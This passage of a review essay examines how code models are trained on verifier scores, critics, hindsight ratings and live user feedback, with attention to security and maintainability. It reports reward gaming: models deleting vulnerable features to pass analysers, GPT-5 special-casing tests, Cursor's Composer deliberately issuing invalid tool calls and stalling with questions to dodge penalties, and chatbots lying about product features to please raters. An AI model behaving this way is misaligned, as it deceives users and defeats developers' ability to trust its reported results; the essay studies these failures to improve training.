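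Adding the tests to the reward does not entirely remove this problem. Under REAL, an empty program that runs and has no faults but fails every test gets 0.5, the same as a working program with an injection vulnerability. Multiplying the two scores would give both programs zero.

REAL's full reward improved both function and maintainability. The 7-billion-parameter model's share of working programs rose from 59.0% to 66.7%, and its share of clean MyPy reports from 15.8% to 92.3%. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code raised the clean share to only 23.1%. But MyPy checks only a small part of maintainability. It would not detect a main function that had grown to 240 lines, or a warning that bypasses LOG_WARNING. Yao and colleagues also measured quality with the same analysers that supplied the reward, so their results cannot show whether the models learned anything beyond satisfying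 those tools.

### Teaching an agent to look for risks

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works on whole software projects. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, which writes less secure code, on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or to test for it. It tended to stop once the feature worked.

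They then had Qwen imitate 1,648 examples of four kinds of work:

- building a feature from an ordinary description (505 examples)
- building a feature with guidance about the vulnerability to avoid (938)
- working out the unstated security requirements before writing any code (95)
- writing tests that a vulnerable version fails and a safe version passes (110)

After this stage, they tried two ways of training the model further. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing both the functional and security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional tests, and a negative reward for failing both.

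The learning algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven attempts work but are insecure and one works and is secure, training discourages the seven. But if four work but are insecure and the other four fail everything, training encourages the insecure ones. The agent learns security from this reward only on tasks where it already sometimes writes code that works and is secure. About 30% of attempts earned the full reward for building a web back end from scratch, compared with 15% for adding a feature to an existing project.

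The other method needs no successful attempts. The model makes word-by-word predictions after seeing a hint about the vulnerability, such as a description of the attack, and is trained to make the same predictions without the hint.

The table shows the results on held-out tasks of both types:

| Training | Back ends: working | Back ends: working and secure | Features: working | Features: working and secure |
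|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Examples, then reinforcement | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Examples, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped with the back ends, where it raised the share of working solutions that were secure from 55% to 67%. On the 100 feature tasks, it increased the number solved securely by at most two, which is little more than the variation between repeated runs.

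SecureVibe also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by up to 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench, and the share of working solutions rose by up to 13.6 points on SusVibes. On SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't measure security, the success rate rose from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%.

These results are evidence that security need not come at the expense of function. However, the examples and hints came from two other models, including the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so Qwen may have become better at programming partly by imitating a stronger model. Wang and colleagues did not train a version on ordinary coding examples alone, so they could not separate the effect of imitation from that of the security training.

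When its training examples included planning and testing as well as coding, the model wrote working and secure back ends 32.2% of the time, against 24.1% with a mixture of similar size that contained only coding. Learning to look for risks evidently taught the model something it did not learn from copying secure code.

### Separate scores

Neither REAL nor SecureVibe uses raters, so they don't show how to weigh a verifier's result against people's preferences. Keeping the scores separate makes the weighting explicit. If raters judge clarity and usefulness while a verifier measures security, a developer can see that clarity has improved while security has declined, and can change the weights without collecting new ratings. Reward models can also learn separate criteria, as the Themis models did.

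Raters need to agree on what each criterion means. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people who independently judged code repairs often disagreed, and that a shared rubric improved their agreement. In the procedure it proposes, a language model drafts a rubric for each bug, two experts correct the draft, and an AI judge applies the corrected rubric.

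The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.75 on repairs where all three raters were unanimous and 0.57 on all 115 repairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge used a rubric to assess whether each repair was valid, which is easier to define than maintainability. Hosking and colleagues' experiment showed that separate questions don't guarantee independent answers, so a verifier is a safer source for a score wherever it can measure the quality directly.

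### AI critics

A developer who wants raters to make the final decision can give them an AI critic, a model that points out possible faults in an output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, then rated critiques partly by whether each one mentioned these bugs. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

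One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, so it checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that an attacker could get past this check with a similarly named folder, such as /safedir2. A rater who tried one file inside /safedir and one in an unrelated place would see nothing wrong.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones than it did.

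McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The critic could direct people's attention to answers worth checking again, but the comparison does not show that it quadrupled their ability to find faults, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the better ratings would produce a better model, because it would have cost too much.

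Later experiments found that AI help can make raters less useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by an AI model. They varied what an AI assistant showed the raters and looked at 280 sentences the assistant had been unsure about.

Showing raters search results with quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters did not see the assistant's own verdict. The evidence helped them when that verdict was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right but worse if it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict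 and confidence, made them less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model with a reason for each. Others received the question broken into smaller parts, most of which a model had already filled in on at least one of the test sets. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote:

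| Assistance | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| Candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller parts | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but assisted raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. That is a serious loss if the purpose of human feedback is to catch what the AI misses. The way Shi and colleagues assigned the conditions does not prove that the assistance caused the difference. Neither their experiment nor DeepMind's involved code.

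For code, these results suggest showing raters evidence they can check, such as the exact text that lets an attacker log in, instead of a verdict that the function is insecure. A rater can repeat the attack in a few seconds and decide how much it matters.

### A comparison at equal cost

Many techniques for improving code use a verifier, but they also call the model several times. To separate the two effects, Kadam compared techniques with a simple baseline that received the same number of calls. The baseline generates several programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, and picks the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser warnings. This baseline also uses a verifier, first as a threshold for function and then to rank programs by quality.

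One of the alternatives was an analyser loop, which sends warnings back to the model and keeps a revision if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. Another was reinforcement learning with a reward based on REAL's, for passing tests and having no warnings. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with four calls for every technique except the single attempt:

| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop | Reinforcement learning, then best of four |
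|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Programs with a security warning | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 27.7% |
| AI judge's score for readability and maintainability (out of 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Working and secure back ends (BaxBench) | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| Working and secure short programs (CWEval) | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 56.2% |

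The analyser loop produced fewer than half as many security warnings as best of four, but its programs did no better when attacked in BaxBench and CWEval, where the differences between the last three columns are within the margin of error. The AI judge also preferred the best-of-four programs to the loop's for all four models in the main comparison.

Verifiers may still be useful. The baseline relies on them, and it raised the share of working and secure back ends by about seven points on the three open models, although the two-point gain on Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. Some of the improvement probably comes from discarding programs that fail the example tests. The comparison does show that more elaborate uses of an analyser often add little beyond reducing that analyser's warnings.

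Kadam also ran 66 prominent techniques, including REAL, on Gemma 4 31B. By the point estimates, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt. But only one, CodeChain, beat the best-of-several baseline on its main measure by more than the margin of error, while 22 did clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, about two such wins would be expected by chance. Among the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 produced fewer warnings than the baseline, but only 6 produced more programs that both worked and were secure.

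Training still has a practical advantage because most of its computation happens once, while best-of-several multiplies the computation for every request. The 66-technique comparison also used short programs, so it is weak evidence about agents like SecureVibe. Wang and colleagues measured one attempt per task, so their results don't show whether choosing among several of the untrained model's attempts would have done as well.

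### Where the blind spot goes

A model can earn a reward for a clean report by removing the fault, by writing the code so that the analyser no longer detects the fault, or by removing the feature that contained it. Dai, Xu and Tao, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found that four well-known methods for making generated code safer often did the last of these, deleting vulnerable code without preserving what it did. In Yao and colleagues' results, PromSec, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised the share of a 3-billion-parameter model's database programs that had no detected flaw from 46% to 96%, but the share that worked fell from 60% to 20%.

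Other studies in Kadam's review found similar gaming:

- Human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed the analyser CodeQL.
- Output that was effectively empty got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index.
- GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on a benchmark built to detect programs that recognise the tests and handle them as special cases.

Wang and colleagues found that agents working on SusVibes often searched online for the project's original repair, and had to block this during evaluation.

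Even without gaming, an analyser detects only the faults its rules describe. In one study that Kadam cites, CodeQL found 27 of 120 human-confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs. In another, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17% of the same programs. Dai and colleagues also found that scanners sometimes give contradictory results and that none covers every kind of flaw.

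In Wang and Huang's model of effort, adding a verifier can worsen the faults it misses. The assumptions are those of the earlier example, with λ at 0.8, but the program now has three equally valuable qualities: functionality, protection from injection, and access control. If the reward covers only functionality, the other two each get 3.7% of the effort. Adding an injection verifier with the same weight as functionality raises injection protection's share to 49% but lowers access control's to 2.0%. The user is still better off overall, because the total value rises from 1.35 to 1.54.

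Something like this happened in a study Kadam describes. Requiring revisions to pass a static analyser raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules did not detect the removal of protective code.

SecureVibe provides evidence in the other direction. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving at least one category of vulnerability absent from its training, the hint-trained agent wrote 30 working solutions, 15 of them secure. The untrained model wrote 16, of which 6 were secure. Part of the gain came from solving more tasks, but the secure share of working solutions also rose, from 38% to 50%. The numbers are small, and some of the new categories may closely resemble old ones. Still, an agent that learns to look for what could go wrong may also avoid faults that no verifier checked for, in which case training on the checked qualities would improve the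 unchecked ones too.

A developer can find out whether the code has improved or only earned a higher reward only by using a test that wasn't part of the reward. For security, the evaluation should use working attacks if an analyser supplied the reward, or new kinds of attack if the reward already came from attacks. Maintainability is harder to check independently because the most convincing test is to modify the program and see how difficult that is.

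## Waiting for outcomes before giving feedback

One way to learn how hard a program is to modify is to ask for a rating only after somebody has had to modify it. This is hindsight feedback, a judgment that a rater gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Besides correcting for poor foresight, it may help raters who lack expertise, because someone who cannot spot an injection flaw can still understand that a stranger has logged in to their account. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that when consequences come later, a single judgment at the time of the interaction may be incomplete or misleading.

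### Foresight and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to choose. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. If the chatbot claims one of them does, the customer will probably be pleased with the advice until the television arrives.

A rating given before delivery reflects what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, the benefit the customer expects given their current beliefs. The chatbot's answers shaped those beliefs, so training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making customers too optimistic. Hindsight value is instead the benefit averaged over the outcomes a simulator predicts. The customer's beliefs still affect what they buy, but no longer affect the judgment of how the purchase turns out. Customers who rate before delivery can see the whole conversation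 but have to predict its consequences, whereas Lang and colleagues' theory deals with raters who cannot see everything an AI system did.

Collecting ratings by making people live with bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, then show the rater the result.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot admits that no television has 8K, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it lies, the customer buys a television and expects a benefit of 1, so the lie scores higher under foresight. A simulator that is wrong 20% of the time would report an unsuitable purchase in 80% of cases and a suitable one in 20%, giving the lie an average score of −0.6. Honesty then scores higher, as it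 would at any error rate below 50%. A more persuasive lie would not change the simulator's report, because the conversation is not an input to the simulator.

This protection is incomplete because the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training can teach the chatbot to recommend that brand. Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors but not consistent ones. For code, the worrying case is a simulator that does not model a certain kind of attack and so always reports that nothing went wrong.

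Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings a rater's comparison closer to the truth. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a benefit by γ for each period they have to wait, and the benefit in any period lies between 0 and 1. If the rater sees consequences up to period N, the estimated difference between two outputs can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

The limit shrinks exponentially as N grows, but slowly for a patient user. With monthly periods and γ = 0.99, a benefit a year away is worth about 89% of the same benefit today, and the largest possible difference between two outputs is 100. After 12 months of hindsight, up to 88 of that difference may still be to come, and getting the limit below 1 takes about 38 years. This is the worst case, and users of most programs learn a good deal about their quality sooner. Still, somebody has to decide how far ahead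 to look. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should state openly whose benefit they are judging and over what horizon.

### The advice experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, while the customer had to ask about them.

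The chatbots were two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer, the outcomes and the rater, so none of the training feedback came from people. It provided 10,000 training comparisons in each setting.

True utility depends on what the customer ends up with:

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the purchase fails to meet their requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid

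Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable television costs $1,000 therefore gets 0.67.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, in all three settings. The table gives the results for Llama 2 in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
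| Reward model | After outcomes from the 70B simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reward model | After outcomes from the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After outcomes from the 70B simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot with immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot with hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions did.

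The 7B simulator was less accurate than the 70B one, but true utility was still positive. This supports the argument that a flawed simulator can help, although here it only had to determine whether a product suited a customer. Predicting what will happen to a program over two years is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

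An AI rater may also be easier to please than a person. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found that simulated users were more sycophantic and more like one another than real users were. The collapse in utility could therefore be partly due to gullible simulated customers.

Liang and colleagues addressed some of this doubt with a human study. They recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each a Llama 3 chatbot trained with one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants asked about products by choosing from a menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

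| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told the two chatbots apart. The study used ten scenarios with answers generated in advance, and other products might have produced larger or smaller gaps.

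The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama 3 scored 0.44 on average before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback about shopping.

Soon after buying, these customers found out whether they had made a mistake, and any mistake was obvious. But a flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years, or forever.

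### Cursor's live training

Most developers of coding agents still extract user feedback from old logs, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). In March 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor described a much faster method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company trains its own coding model, Composer, on what users do with the model's work. The editor records users' responses to the current version. The company then converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks the result on its benchmarks and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

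In a trial that compared versions of Composer on real users, the measure of whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase improved by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A reinforcement learning course from Daily Dose of Data Science gives both measures as examples of the reward, but Jackson and colleagues report them only as results of the trial. They say part of the reward comes from the model's edits, but do not publish the formula.

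An edit that survives is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has had a chance to work with it. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit must last to count as persistent. The unsafe login function would do well on this measure, because it works in the first hour and may persist for years if nobody notices the flaw.

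Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways:

- Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these requests as failures.
- Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

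Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users complain, whereas a benchmark records only a higher score. That is plausible for faults users notice, but they cannot complain about a vulnerability they don't know they have. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that users may also reward behaviour that serves them badly.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, so users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Their feedback should then be less frequent but more informative. Even so, a delay of several hours is short compared with the time poor structure takes to slow a project down.

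### Preferences in later commits

Software project histories already contain years of revisions made with hindsight. Each change is saved as a commit, usually with a short message explaining it. If a developer replaces a pasted name with a placeholder six months after writing a login function, the two versions form a preference pair, and the later version is the one the developer wishes they had written.

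Liu and colleagues used this idea in CodeFavor, the method behind the two preference models they tested on CodePrefBench. They had Llama 3 70B explain what changed in each of 22,469 Python commits and discard those whose changes were trivial or unclear. For the rest, the model rewrote the earlier and later versions of the code to bring out the difference, wrote a request that both could answer, and named the criterion on which the later one was better. This left 20,641 pairs, about 92% of the commits. These pairs made up a third of the training examples, and the rest came from a stronger model correcting a weaker one, which involves no delay and no human judgment.

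The method assumes that later code is better, which Liu and colleagues say is often true because software tends to improve as it is developed. But a developer may change code because the requirements have changed, in which case the old version was fine for its original purpose. Some commits come minutes after the original and contain almost no hindsight. The language model also has to infer why the developer made the change, and it may find an improvement because the prompt tells it to look for one.

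A more basic limitation of commits as a record of latent quality is that they show only the flaws somebody found and fixed. An undiscovered vulnerability produces no pair, and neither does a function that was secure from the start. A model can still learn from the repaired functions that placeholders are better than pasted names, and that lesson may carry over to flaws of the same type, but it is unlikely to carry over to types that developers seldom notice.

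### How long it takes to see an exploit

A developer could instead release many programs and wait for attackers to find the bad ones. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of leading to an exploit in any given year. The probability that n flawed deployments all get through one month unharmed is 0.99^(n/12). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, the developer needs this to fall to 5%:

n = 12 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 3,577

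So the developer must watch about 3,600 flawed deployments for a month, and will see three exploits on average. The other flawed programs will have no recorded exploits, just like secure ones. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and the chance that any one of these deployments is exploited in that hour is about one in 870,000.

Detecting an improvement takes far more data. If a safer design halves the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, the developer would need to watch about 56,000 deployments of each design for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the owner notices every exploit and that attacks occur independently, but an attacker who automates an exploit may hit thousands of sites in a week after years without an attack.

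The effect on preference feedback is easy to work out. Suppose a rater compares a secure and an insecure program after both have been in use for some time. If an attacker has exploited the insecure one, the rater picks the secure one, and otherwise the rater picks at random. The last row gives the earlier estimate for raters who notice flaws as often as uninstructed code reviewers did:

| What the rater knows | Secure program wins | Score gap |
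|---|---|---|
| One month of use | 50.04% | 0.002 |
| One year of use | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| Ten years of use | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| Nothing beyond an ordinary reading of the code | 56% | 0.24 |

Ten years of waiting would teach a reward model less than one ordinary reading by a reviewer who wasn't even looking for security flaws.

A choice between two programs does not record how much harm the rejected one caused. An exploit that bankrupts a company counts as one lost comparison, the same as an untidy layout. A developer could instead use the cost of each incident as the reward, but a few huge losses would then dominate the data, and whether a given program suffered one would mostly be luck.

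### Voters and disasters

People may not credit prevention even after living through the period in which it worked. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. They separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection.

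Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

One possible explanation that Healy and Malhotra propose is that voters can see a relief payment but not the damage that flood defences prevent. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. They found more direct support for the explanation that voters reward money paid to individuals. Relief paid to communities earned no votes either, and almost all preparedness spending went to communities. Simple short-sightedness explained the data less well, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect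 as spending over three years.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. In a survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% would prioritize relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, knowing that any extra spending had required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention increased support for governors 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

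Answers about imaginary governors have no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. Eleven is too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but voters clearly don't reject it. A later experiment, *Prevention or relief?* (2026), asked Americans about a fictional town under threat of flooding and likewise found no greater support for relief than for prevention.

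*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that politicians can underspend on prevention even when voters are unbiased. In its model, where politicians have private information about their own motives, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at high rates while knowing that the incumbents spend too little on prevention.

Gilens and colleagues favour the explanation that voters value prevention but seldom hear about it, which would reconcile the election results with the surveys. If so, voters undervalue prevention by the standard of informed preference. The parallel with raters is loose, since a vote depends on many issues and a rater compares just two outputs. But it suggests that a rater who waits for the outcome also needs to see the outcome of the alternative.

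In the human study by Liang and colleagues, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom an honest chatbot had saved from a bad purchase never found out. But in the training, the simulated rater compared two conversations and could see when only one had ended in a bad purchase.

### Provoking the failure

For code, a developer can create that comparison by running the same attack on both login functions, so the rater sees it succeed on one and fail on the other. If the risk of such an attack is 1% a year, the owner of the unsafe function would wait a century on average for a real one to show the same thing.

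Testing programs with attacks also gives a much stronger training signal than waiting. If a set of attacks exposes half of all flaws, and raters pick the secure program whenever they see a successful attack, the secure program wins 75% of the time. The score gap is 1.10, about 55 times the gap from a year of waiting.

Even a perfectly accurate language model that simulates the future would report an exploit in only one simulated year out of a hundred, because exploits are that rare. The developer therefore has to ask specifically what happens if somebody attacks. Running the attack is usually better than simulating it, because it avoids the simulator's mistakes and provides more detail. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that feedback from running code often identifies the exact condition that the code violated, whereas a fall in user satisfaction does not.

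Staged attacks have the opposite problem from waiting, because they make a rare event look certain. A rater who has just watched a break-in may insist on protection the user doesn't need. Healy and Malhotra suggest that something similar happened after the September 11 attacks, when the US government may have focused too much on airline security.

An informed preference also accounts for how likely the attack is and how much it would cost. Suppose the secure version takes an extra hour of work, worth $100, and the unsafe version has about a 3% chance of being exploited over the three years the program will run. If a break-in would cost the owner $50,000, the expected loss is about $1,500 and the extra hour is worthwhile. If it would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $30, and the owner may reasonably choose the unsafe version. So the rater should see an estimate of the risk along with the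 attack. That estimate will often be rough, and for a new kind of program there may be little to base it on.

Real incidents remain useful because attackers think of things that developers do not. A developer who learns of one exploit can turn it into a test and run it on every other program, including the thousands whose owners have been lucky so far. Three exploits in a month would be almost useless as ratings of the three programs concerned, but they are valuable as a source of tests for other programs.

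Maintainability has to be tested differently, by giving somebody a change to make. In one FrontierCode task, a model sent only the first line of a long warning through LOG_WARNING. A developer could ask a coding agent to send all warnings to a file, then test whether each long warning arrives whole. If the agent changes only LOG_WARNING, as the design intends, the program fails the test. If the agent notices the lines that bypass LOG_WARNING and moves them too, the program passes, but the change takes more work than it would have in the version the maintainer wanted.

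Such tasks usually produce a graded result, such as the number of steps the agent took or the number of tests it broke, whereas an attack either works or doesn't. The results are also noisier because an agent may do better on a second attempt at the same change, so the developer has to repeat each task several times on both versions. A capable agent may also cope easily with tangled code that would hold up a person for a day, which matters if people will maintain the program.

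The hardest part is choosing the change. A program designed to make switching databases easy is easier to maintain only if the database changes, and until then the extra structure is one more thing to understand. Commit histories can help. A developer could take a two-year-old version of a project, have a model write one of its features, and then apply the changes the project later needed. That history may be in the model's training data, so private projects would make a better test. The changes should also vary between training rounds, or the model may learn to write code that is easy to change in a few familiar ways but hard to change in others.
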